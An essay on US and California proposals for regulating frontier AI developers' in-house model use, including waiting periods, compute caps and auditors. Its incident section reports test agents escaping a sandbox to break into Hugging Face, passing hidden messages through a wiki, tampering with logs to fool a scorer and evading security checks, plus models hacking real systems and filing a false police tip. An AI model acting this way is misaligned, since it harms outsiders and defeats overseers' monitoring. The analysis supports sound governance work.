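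The FRONTIER Act would go beyond reporting and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the in-house use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to about 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Unless the order provided otherwise, the suspension would also cover models that the developer later trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output. That provision addresses the worry that a faulty model could pass its faults to a successor before anyone stopped it.

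Both texts would displace state law. The June draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. FPF expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The draft's own transparency rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The FRONTIER Act's bar on state enforcement has no end date, but it covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing, and incident reporting. These make up most of what the state laws contain. The Act bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether a law already in force is new. Its list of subjects also mentions development, training, evaluation, release and deployment, but not in-house use. A state could therefore argue that it can still enforce its requirement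 for quarterly summaries, although the list includes disclosures about a model's capabilities, which such summaries would normally contain.

Congress may not settle this soon. In December 2026, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act had still not been formally introduced. When a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

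### California's proposed changes

California has meanwhile moved to strengthen its own law, SB 53. OpenAI called for amendments to it in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face break-in. Up to September, the debate would have been about better reports, but by November the governor's office was proposing measures that went well beyond them.

The governor's plan of 18 November came from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. The state would set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to each company. Companies would undergo independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, so testing would begin before they had a finished model to release. The plan also calls for wider incident reporting, transparency about automated AI research, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement,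 which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill along these lines, AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would cover more companies and extend the state's rules to model development. Bauer-Kahan's page on the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors.

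The bill's most important change is the "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor who works within the company. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who supports the bill, sums it up in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Mowshowitz expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems.

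Embedded evaluators would address the complaint about summaries more directly than a longer summary could. They could look at the test results, ask why a figure changed, and notice a model that the report doesn't mention. They might also make the word "extensively" matter less, since they could see staff using a model before the company had decided whether to call that use extensive. These benefits depend on what access the evaluators get and how independent they remain after months of working among the people they assess.

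The lower threshold would also cover smaller models, including some that developers use only in-house. But a count of training operations still doesn't measure what a model has permission to do. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and limit in-house use itself.

AB 1 could also conflict with the federal proposals. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, as written, could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. The FRONTIER Act would be a more direct obstacle, because independent auditing is one of the three subjects it would bar states from regulating.

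## The case for regulating the developer or the in-house use itself

Reporting duties don't stop a developer from using a new model in-house as soon as it likes. Two other groups of proposals go further, and neither depends on a product reaching the market. One would regulate the company as a whole, however its models are used. The other would restrict in-house use directly, either by making staff wait before they work with a new model or by limiting how much computing power the company can use to build the next one.

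### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying the law to the few companies that build the most capable AI, which they estimate at five to ten in the United States, rather than to particular models or uses. The law might apply once a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, passed a set amount. They note that American law often works this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

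Much of their case is about the faults of the usual alternative, a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer operations than the bill's threshold.

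Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate training data, or to run the part of a failed training run that it had to repeat. In their hardest example, a developer uses a covered model in-house to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor with too little compute to meet the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor is covered because a covered model helped to invent it, and whether the same applies to every later model. Different states could reach different answers.

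None of this affects whether an entity-based law applies. The company's duties begin when its spending crosses the threshold, and they cover training, stored weights, in-house use and release. A company-wide security duty would therefore protect a finished model from theft before staff began to use it. Officials would also know which companies to question before they knew what models existed. This would ease the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

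An entity trigger determines who has duties, but some of those duties will need triggers of their own, which can bring back the difficulty about dates. Ball and Ramakrishnan's two examples of duties avoid this because a company can carry them out continuously. They are protecting algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building better models, and watching for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. But a duty to test each model before staff rely on it would still need definitions of a new model and of reliance.

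Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the list of duties open and say their structure could include light or strict rules. But they say the main task of such a law, at least for now, may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. That suggests starting with disclosure and perhaps inspection, much as the state laws do, and adding restrictions only if the evidence supports them.

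### Setting the spending threshold

Legislators have so far relied heavily on revenue to separate large developers from small ones. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. A later Assembly analysis says amendments raised it to $500 million in response to opposition. Spending is a better measure for in-house use because it also covers companies that sell nothing.

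But a spending threshold can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year, and a start-up spends $80 million to build a model that matches what the largest companies had a year earlier. The start-up would have no duties under the law, even if it used the model for the same sensitive work. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that their proposal concerns the newest risks, which appear first at companies spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They accept that rules about models and uses should keep a secondary role, and such rules could cover the start-up.

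That answer depends on frontier AI staying expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research could find designs that need far less training compute, which would make a compute threshold less accurate. If an outsider made or stole such a discovery, it would weaken a spending threshold too. The discovery would matter less inside a large developer, because the law would still cover the developer based on its total spending, even if its best model had cost little to train.

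The threshold can also cover too many companies. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on software for self-driving cars without building anything like a frontier model. Legislators could exclude such a company by counting only spending on "frontier" AI, but then they would have to define a frontier model and would face most of the questions about training compute again.

### A waiting period before in-house use

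An entity-based law could still allow staff to use a new model the day engineers finish it. Delaying only the public release would not change that, and the developer could use the model to build a better one in the meantime. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays for this reason, unless development and in-house use also slow down.

In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a way to delay in-house use. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The developer would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each checkpoint it wanted to use and file the hash with an outside auditor. Changing even one number in the weights produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so the auditor would hold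 nothing worth stealing. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

With a 10-day wait, the timeline might look like this:

1. On 1 March the developer files the hash of checkpoint A and starts testing it. Training continues, because the proposal does not count further training of a model's own weights as in-house use.
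2. On 8 March it files the hash of checkpoint B, an improved version.
3. On 11 March staff can begin using checkpoint A for their work.
4. On 18 March they can switch to checkpoint B.

The rule delays each model but does not stop new ones from arriving. If the developer files a hash every week, staff get a new version every week, each ten days old when they receive it. With a 90-day wait, checkpoint A would become available on 30 May and checkpoint B on 6 June, still a week apart. annawang also considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but rejected this partly because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing.

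A longer wait lets testers look for different problems. Ten days may be enough to find out whether a model helps with dangerous requests, but annawang expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to appear, such as those involving memory, very long tasks or large groups of agents working together.

The proposal covers a family of models only when at least one of its checkpoints exceeds a minimum level of capability and is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Because the comparison is with the last model that waited, many small improvements can add up to trigger the rule. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would pay a penalty.

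The hash also removes the need to argue over which changes to the weights are material, since any change produces a new hash. But changes outside the weights don't affect it. If, on 12 March, engineers gave checkpoint A permission to start training runs, its hash would stay the same even though the model had become considerably more dangerous.

The core rule also gives developers a reason not to fix faults. Suppose testers find a fault in checkpoint A on 9 March. Retraining the model to fix it would change the weights and start a new wait, while staff could begin using the unfixed model two days later. Because the rule sets a minimum testing time but no pass mark, a developer in a hurry might use the faulty version. A requirement to resolve serious findings before use would help, but someone would then have to judge which findings were serious.

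### Delays for AI research only

Other proposals would let staff use a new model for most purposes but not for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested one in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter about slowing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least a set number of months earlier, tentatively nine.

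Under that rule, a model that finished training on 1 January 2027 could not help build other models until 1 October. In the meantime, the developer could sell it and continue research with people and older models. The rule is partly meant to slow the loop in which each model helps produce the next. Lifland and colleagues also want to delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals, a danger that Stix and colleagues associate with a "schemer". An older model should be less able to do either.

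Lifland and colleagues offer the nine-month rule as one of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would set minimum shares of computing power, perhaps 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety work, leaving little for building more capable models. The last would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. They consider this last option ideal in principle but acknowledge it needs more preparation and depends on subjective judgements.

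Anthropic's chief executive supports a shorter version of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists speed limits on self-improving AI among five principles for legislation, although he still opposes stopping or pausing AI development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) report that he proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for in-house AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

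In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes replacing the fixed delay with a rule that developers may use only publicly released models for in-house research. This would reverse the incentive to keep the best models private, because a company would have to release a model before using it to build another. It would also let outsiders examine the models used in this research. But a developer eager to speed up its research might release a model too early, and lawmakers would have to decide whether an in-house copy with fewer safeguards still counted as the released model.

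### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1, the bill on embedded evaluators. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of SB 27 and is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Becker complained that a race between companies is "eclipsing safety checks" (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

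Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support it and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but also describe the bill's weaknesses at length.

SB 27 combines the entity-based approach with a compute threshold. Its main rules would apply to a "very large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay. It must also have trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

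From 1 April 2027, such a developer would face two limits. The first would cap the share of its computing power that goes to frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a delay that would start when the developer last changes a frontier model's weights. During the delay, the developer could train or evaluate the model, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

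The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the delay blank. The developer in the earlier example finished a model in January and had it writing training code from February. With a 60-day delay, if engineers last altered the model on 31 January, it could not start that work until 1 April. If they kept altering it every week, it could never start, so they would have to set aside a copy and leave it unchanged for 60 days before using it.

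From July 2027, the bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary of the senator's press release, the agency could also delay or limit the in-house use of models that automate AI research. Before taking such steps, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

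Under the bill, companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, the results of staff surveys and how they divided their computing power. A developer that broke the law could face court orders and daily fines of up to $1 million per violation or a still unspecified percentage of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

The table compares the four delays.

| Proposal | Length | When the delay starts | What the developer can't do during it |
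|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When the developer files a checkpoint's hash | Use it in-house for anything except safety testing |
| Lifland and colleagues | Perhaps nine months | When training finishes | Use the model to automate AI research |
| Amodei, as described by Gould and Bostock | 60 to 90 days | After the company trains a new frontier model | Use the model for in-house AI research |
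| SB 27 | Not yet set | When the model's weights last change | Use the model or its output to advance frontier AI research |

The new legislature is considering at least one bill stricter than SB 27. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and Mowshowitz calls another bill, SB 11, an outright moratorium. He endorses SB 27 but says he would not have a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

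The bill's starting date is ambitious, since the session begins in earnest on 4 January. The draft Great American AI Act, if enacted, could also block the bill, because a cap on research computing is clearly among the state rules on AI development that it would override.

### How much research speed a delay would cost

The most obvious objection to delays is that they slow useful research along with dangerous research. Gould and Bostock estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The total delay is more than twice as long as a single wait, presumably because each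 new system has to wait.

These figures forecast something nobody has yet observed, so their precision is misleading. But the reasoning behind them is sound and supports both sides. It suggests that a company could accept a short wait without losing much, but also that the wait would give society little extra time to prepare, which is Gould and Bostock's criticism of Amodei's proposal. Their criticism has less force against annawang's proposal, which is meant to find faults before staff rely on a model. A ten-day wait that revealed a serious fault would be worthwhile even if it hardly slowed research.

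A compute cap would probably slow research more at first. In the blog version of a proposal for such caps, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting work on more capable models to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would postpone an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI-driven AI progress, by about a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its computing power for this work. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might also postpone the explosion by about a year, but call that estimate quite optimistic. They expect the cap to have a strong immediate effect and the delay to matter more once AI systems do all the research.

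### Foreign competition

Limits that slow only American companies might help Chinese ones catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can accept some delay because its main advantage is a ninefold lead in AI computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more of them at once and carry out more experiments. Parrack says the argument might fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on chips stopped working.

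Slower progress at the American frontier might slow China as well. Lifland and colleagues point out in their August proposal that Chinese companies learn from American models, by training on their answers or by stealing methods and weights, and would have less to learn from. But this benefit requires good security, because a waiting period restrains only the developer. A spy who copied a model on its first day could use it for AI research while its developer was still waiting.

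Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that domestic rules can go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Parrack's view that the United States can accept a modest delay is compatible with this, but such a delay may be too short for safety.

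### Delayed defensive uses

A new model may be most valuable to defenders in its first weeks, before attackers have anything similar. A ban on all in-house use would stop a developer's security staff from using the new model to monitor older ones or to find flaws in the company's software, as Anthropic's partners could with Claude Mythos Preview.

annawang's answer is an emergency exception. The auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident, for example when a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or cancel the permission. This covers emergencies but not ordinary security work, which prevents incidents before anyone can point to one.

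SB 27 handles the problem better by exempting safety and security work from the delay. But the exemption creates a different risk. A security monitor needs wide access to the company's systems, and staff would be giving that access to the company's newest model, possibly before they had finished testing it.

### Evasion

Any exemption gives companies a reason to describe their models or their work in ways that qualify for it. Under SB 27, a developer might avoid the delay without misdescribing anything, because the delay covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training methods are improving fast enough that a new model below that threshold may outperform a larger one from several months earlier, so a developer could do its research with a series of small new models and never have to wait. Lifland and colleagues call this one of their two main concerns, the other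 being that the limits may come too late or be too mild. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

They also worry that developers could avoid the bill's $1 billion test, because it counts only spending on models above the same threshold. And a start-up could do AI research with a large developer's newest model as soon as it went on sale, then pass the results back. Neither company would have to wait, and the work would not count towards the large developer's cap. Legislators could treat research that a start-up does for a developer as the developer's own, but a start-up that made a discovery independently and then sold it would be harder to deal with.

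annawang's version leaves less room for this kind of evasion, since it bars almost all in-house use and compares models by capability, not size. Its weak point is the exemption for safety testing. A tester might ask a model to improve some real training code, supposedly to see whether it inserts a flaw, and then keep the improvement. One remedy would be to let the company keep nothing that a model produced during the waiting period except the test results.

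### The demands on auditors

A waiting period is fairly easy to audit. The auditor records when it receives each model's hash, then later checks that the models running on the company's servers match hashes whose wait has ended. The auditor needs access to those servers and some assurance that it has seen all of them. Judging whether a family of models is "substantially more capable" takes more skill, but the auditor would need to do it only occasionally.

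A compute cap requires much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an audit might work. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who started it, what code or model it used and how long it ran. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of projects from the second group. An outside auditor then checks the disclosure.

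Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a developer that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent. An error of that size would not hide a company that ignored the cap, but it could make it unclear whether a company near the limit had broken the law.

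SB 27 would begin with weaker checks than these. Independent verification of the monthly reports would not start until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and Lifland and colleagues note that the state would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime. They also object that the bill would let each developer choose how to count its operations, which would give companies with many kinds of chips more ways to make the total look small.

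### Functional and mechanical triggers

Each of these proposals uses a functional trigger, a mechanical trigger, or both. A functional trigger depends on what a system does, such as writing code that trains other models, while a mechanical trigger depends on something countable, such as operations, dollars or days.

Functional triggers are more accurate because they apply to the dangerous activity, whatever the size of the model. But someone has to classify the activity, which is hard because work at AI companies can fit more than one category. Better debugging software, for example, helps engineers build both safer and more capable models. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. SB 27 bars uses that "materially improve" frontier training, so a developer and a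 regulator could disagree about almost any useful tool.

Mechanical triggers such as a date or a hash are usually easier to check. Compute is less straightforward, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about failed runs and generated data show, and even a perfect count of it may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that developers could game this measure. For example, an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

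Legislators can sometimes replace a question about what a project is for with one that is easier to check. The August proposal from Lifland and colleagues would require a company to publish the code and results of everything it did with its safety allocation, with limited exceptions. The company would have little reason to pass off valuable capabilities work as safety research, because its competitors could read it, and auditors would not have to decide whether each project counted as safety research.

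Another way to simplify checking is to restrict a broader category. If all in-house use beyond testing is banned, auditors don't have to distinguish AI research from accounting, but the company also has to wait to use the system for accounting. A ban limited to AI research avoids that delay but requires auditors to find out what the engineers are doing with the system.

A trigger needs to be more accurate when its errors do more harm. If a spending threshold wrongly subjects a company to a reporting law, the company writes some unnecessary reports. If a compute threshold wrongly subjects a harmless model to a research ban, useful work stops, and if it misses a dangerous model, the ban fails at its main purpose. Crude mechanical triggers are therefore good enough for deciding which companies must report and admit auditors. A limit on in-house research also needs a functional test, and auditors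 who can see enough of the company's work to apply it.

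## Whether serious harm occurs before release

People who favour waiting until release to regulate a model assume that it does little harm while only its developer has it. Those who want reporting duties or limits on in-house use think serious harm can come earlier. For a long time both sides had little evidence beyond hypothetical scenarios, but since July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that models they were testing got into other organisations' systems.

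Most of these cases happened during testing, not real in-house work. This matters because a rule about in-house use may not cover tests, and because developers often test a model with its safeguards off and with instructions it would never receive in ordinary work.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the best-documented case, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and ran the models as agents in an isolated environment that should have had no open internet connection. OpenAI's controls failed, and the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

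Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, had the smaller role. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model of comparable scale, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI first called this a "pre-release model", which suggested a future product, but a week later it updated its announcement to say that it had never intended to release the model (OpenAI, 2026). A law triggered by release would therefore never have applied to it.

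A small number of employees also used this model for internal research. But the break-in came from the tests, and OpenAI's report doesn't trace any of the damage to that research.

People inside OpenAI saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. The table combines OpenAI's report with Forlini's (2026) account in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

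| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, who decided the run could continue |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests | Security leaders, who did not realise how much the agents were communicating |
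| 8 to 13 July | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Hugging Face, which did not know whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | Neither company knew the source |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | Both companies |
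| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | The public |

OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Its account of who knew what in May and June is hard to check. It let two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated.

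The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

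The breach was serious for Hugging Face, though nobody is known to have been hurt. A month later the company was exploring a sale at a valuation of $13 billion, so the attack evidently did not ruin the business. The harm was far smaller than the disasters that most frontier AI laws address.

The break-in also weakens the argument that few people are exposed to a model before release. Exposure in that argument means talking to the model, but the agents attacked Hugging Face without any employee asking them to. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. A developer that can run this many agents can affect outsiders even without many customers.

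### What EU law required

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, and that the EU AI Act required its provider to secure it and report serious incidents. The copies in the test had fewer safeguards than the commercial version, but the duties probably still covered them, because the Commission treats versions built from the same large pre-training run as one model.

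Those duties cover some of what happens before release. Article 55 requires a provider to assess the systemic risks of developing its models as well as those of marketing and using them (European Union, 2024). A provider with a model on the market would therefore have to consider the risks of its own tests on that model.

It is harder to tell whether Article 55 covers the model mainly responsible for the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that it may not, because the duties begin when a provider places a model on the market and OpenAI never did so with this one. Under Pistillo's reading, the model might be covered because employees used it for research, but only if some of them worked in the EU and no research exclusion applied. It would also be covered if it came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI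 says only that the two are comparable in scale.

Legal duties were clearest for GPT-5.6, the model that did less damage. Its agents got one Hugging Face server to run their code and copied small amounts of private data. A regulator that could consider only those acts would see a much smaller incident than the one Hugging Face experienced.

It is also uncertain whether the break-in met the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers

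- death or serious harm to health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights,
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property fits best, and the third item might apply if the stolen data included personal information. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI's five days began on 20 July, when it made the connection to Hugging Face, it had until 25 July. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident, but the Commission could not have fined it before 2 August, when its power to impose fines began.

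### What California law required

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under California's SB 53, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

SB 53's reporting duty covers a frontier developer's models whether or not it has released them, so the break-in would still not have been reportable in California if GPT-5.6 Sol had carried it out alone. The obstacle there was the amount of harm, whereas in the EU it was the model's market status.

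The state's answer is open to doubt because the break-in might fall under SB 53's category for models that deceive their own developers. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood published their finding that the agents had evaded automated security checks and had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, mainly to fool the test's automated scorer.

The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and a court might not treat deceiving OpenAI as part of the exercise. Even then, the state would have to show that the deception had raised the risk of a catastrophe. The office has not changed its position, and later told Mission Local that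 the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

OpenAI also had to follow its own published framework, including any promises about managing the risks of internal use. Whether it complied could depend on whether testing counts as internal use. If "internal use" means only real work, those promises might not cover an evaluation, even one involving a model that employees also used for research. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

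### What general law allowed

Fifteen state attorneys general relied on older laws when they wrote to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including everything about the unreleased model, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until the company could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way".

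The letter said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws, but did not name a specific statute. It warned that a court could penalise the company for failing to keep the records if a lawsuit followed, but did not order OpenAI to hand anything over.

Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 20 August, with answers due by 14 September. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests, which cover all materials on the unreleased model, the safety measures around the test, any similar intrusions by OpenAI's models, and the losses of "any person". The state could request these records without first showing that OpenAI had sold or released the model.

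But Alabama issued the subpoena under a consumer-protection statute, which may limit what the state can do with the answers. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety* notes that none of the requests mentions Alabama consumers, and calls this the obvious ground for an objection. Nobody bought the internal model, so a consumer claim would be easier to build around GPT-5.6 Sol, which people in Alabama could have bought access to after relying on what OpenAI said about safety. The state might instead argue that OpenAI misled customers about how carefully it ran the company as a whole.

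Criminal law would treat the released and unreleased models alike. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because OpenAI's staff had told the models to hack without telling them to attack Hugging Face. California's Attorney General opened an investigation before suing the company.

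These tools are useful mainly after an incident becomes public. Alabama's subpoena defines the intrusion by referring to OpenAI's own blog post and Hugging Face's report. Without those accounts, the state would not have known what to ask for. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no law required the developer of the models that did the hacking to tell the public.

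### Other intrusions during tests

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it said that several models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, reached the systems without breaking out. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

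Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is a fair reason not to treat a hacking test as typical of everyday in-house work. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions.

Another OpenAI case caused little or no measurable harm. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The European Commission has said that OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki but has not said when. Nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, so the filing doesn't settle whether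 the Act covers unreleased models.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by a model it was already selling. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them, although it had none. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the model was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

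Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than two months after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained about the delay. The harm was slight compared with a break-in, but a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time and distress a victim's family.

This case is closer to in-house use than the others. Anderson describes it as one of several incidents during tests, but a model that makes up example tasks also produces material its developer might use to train or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues would count generating training data as privileged in-house work. Outsiders can't classify the incident with confidence without knowing what Anthropic wanted the tasks for.

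This case is hard to blame on the market trigger alone. Haiku 4.5 was on sale, so any duty that begins with release had already begun, yet the police heard nothing for more than two months. Duties at release mostly concern the product customers receive, and here Anthropic was running the model for its own purposes. A false tip would also fall short of the harm that SB 53 requires for an incident report, and probably short of the EU's definition. An earlier trigger would not have helped the police unless the law also required Anthropic to look for such incidents and tell the people affected.

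### Weaknesses in cryptography

Models can also create danger before release without taking any harmful action. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but both are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027.

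These findings are an example of dangerous knowledge that existed before any customer had the models, not of harm, since nobody has reported an attack that used them. A thief who stole the researchers' notes would not need the models, and never releasing the models would not make the notes safe.

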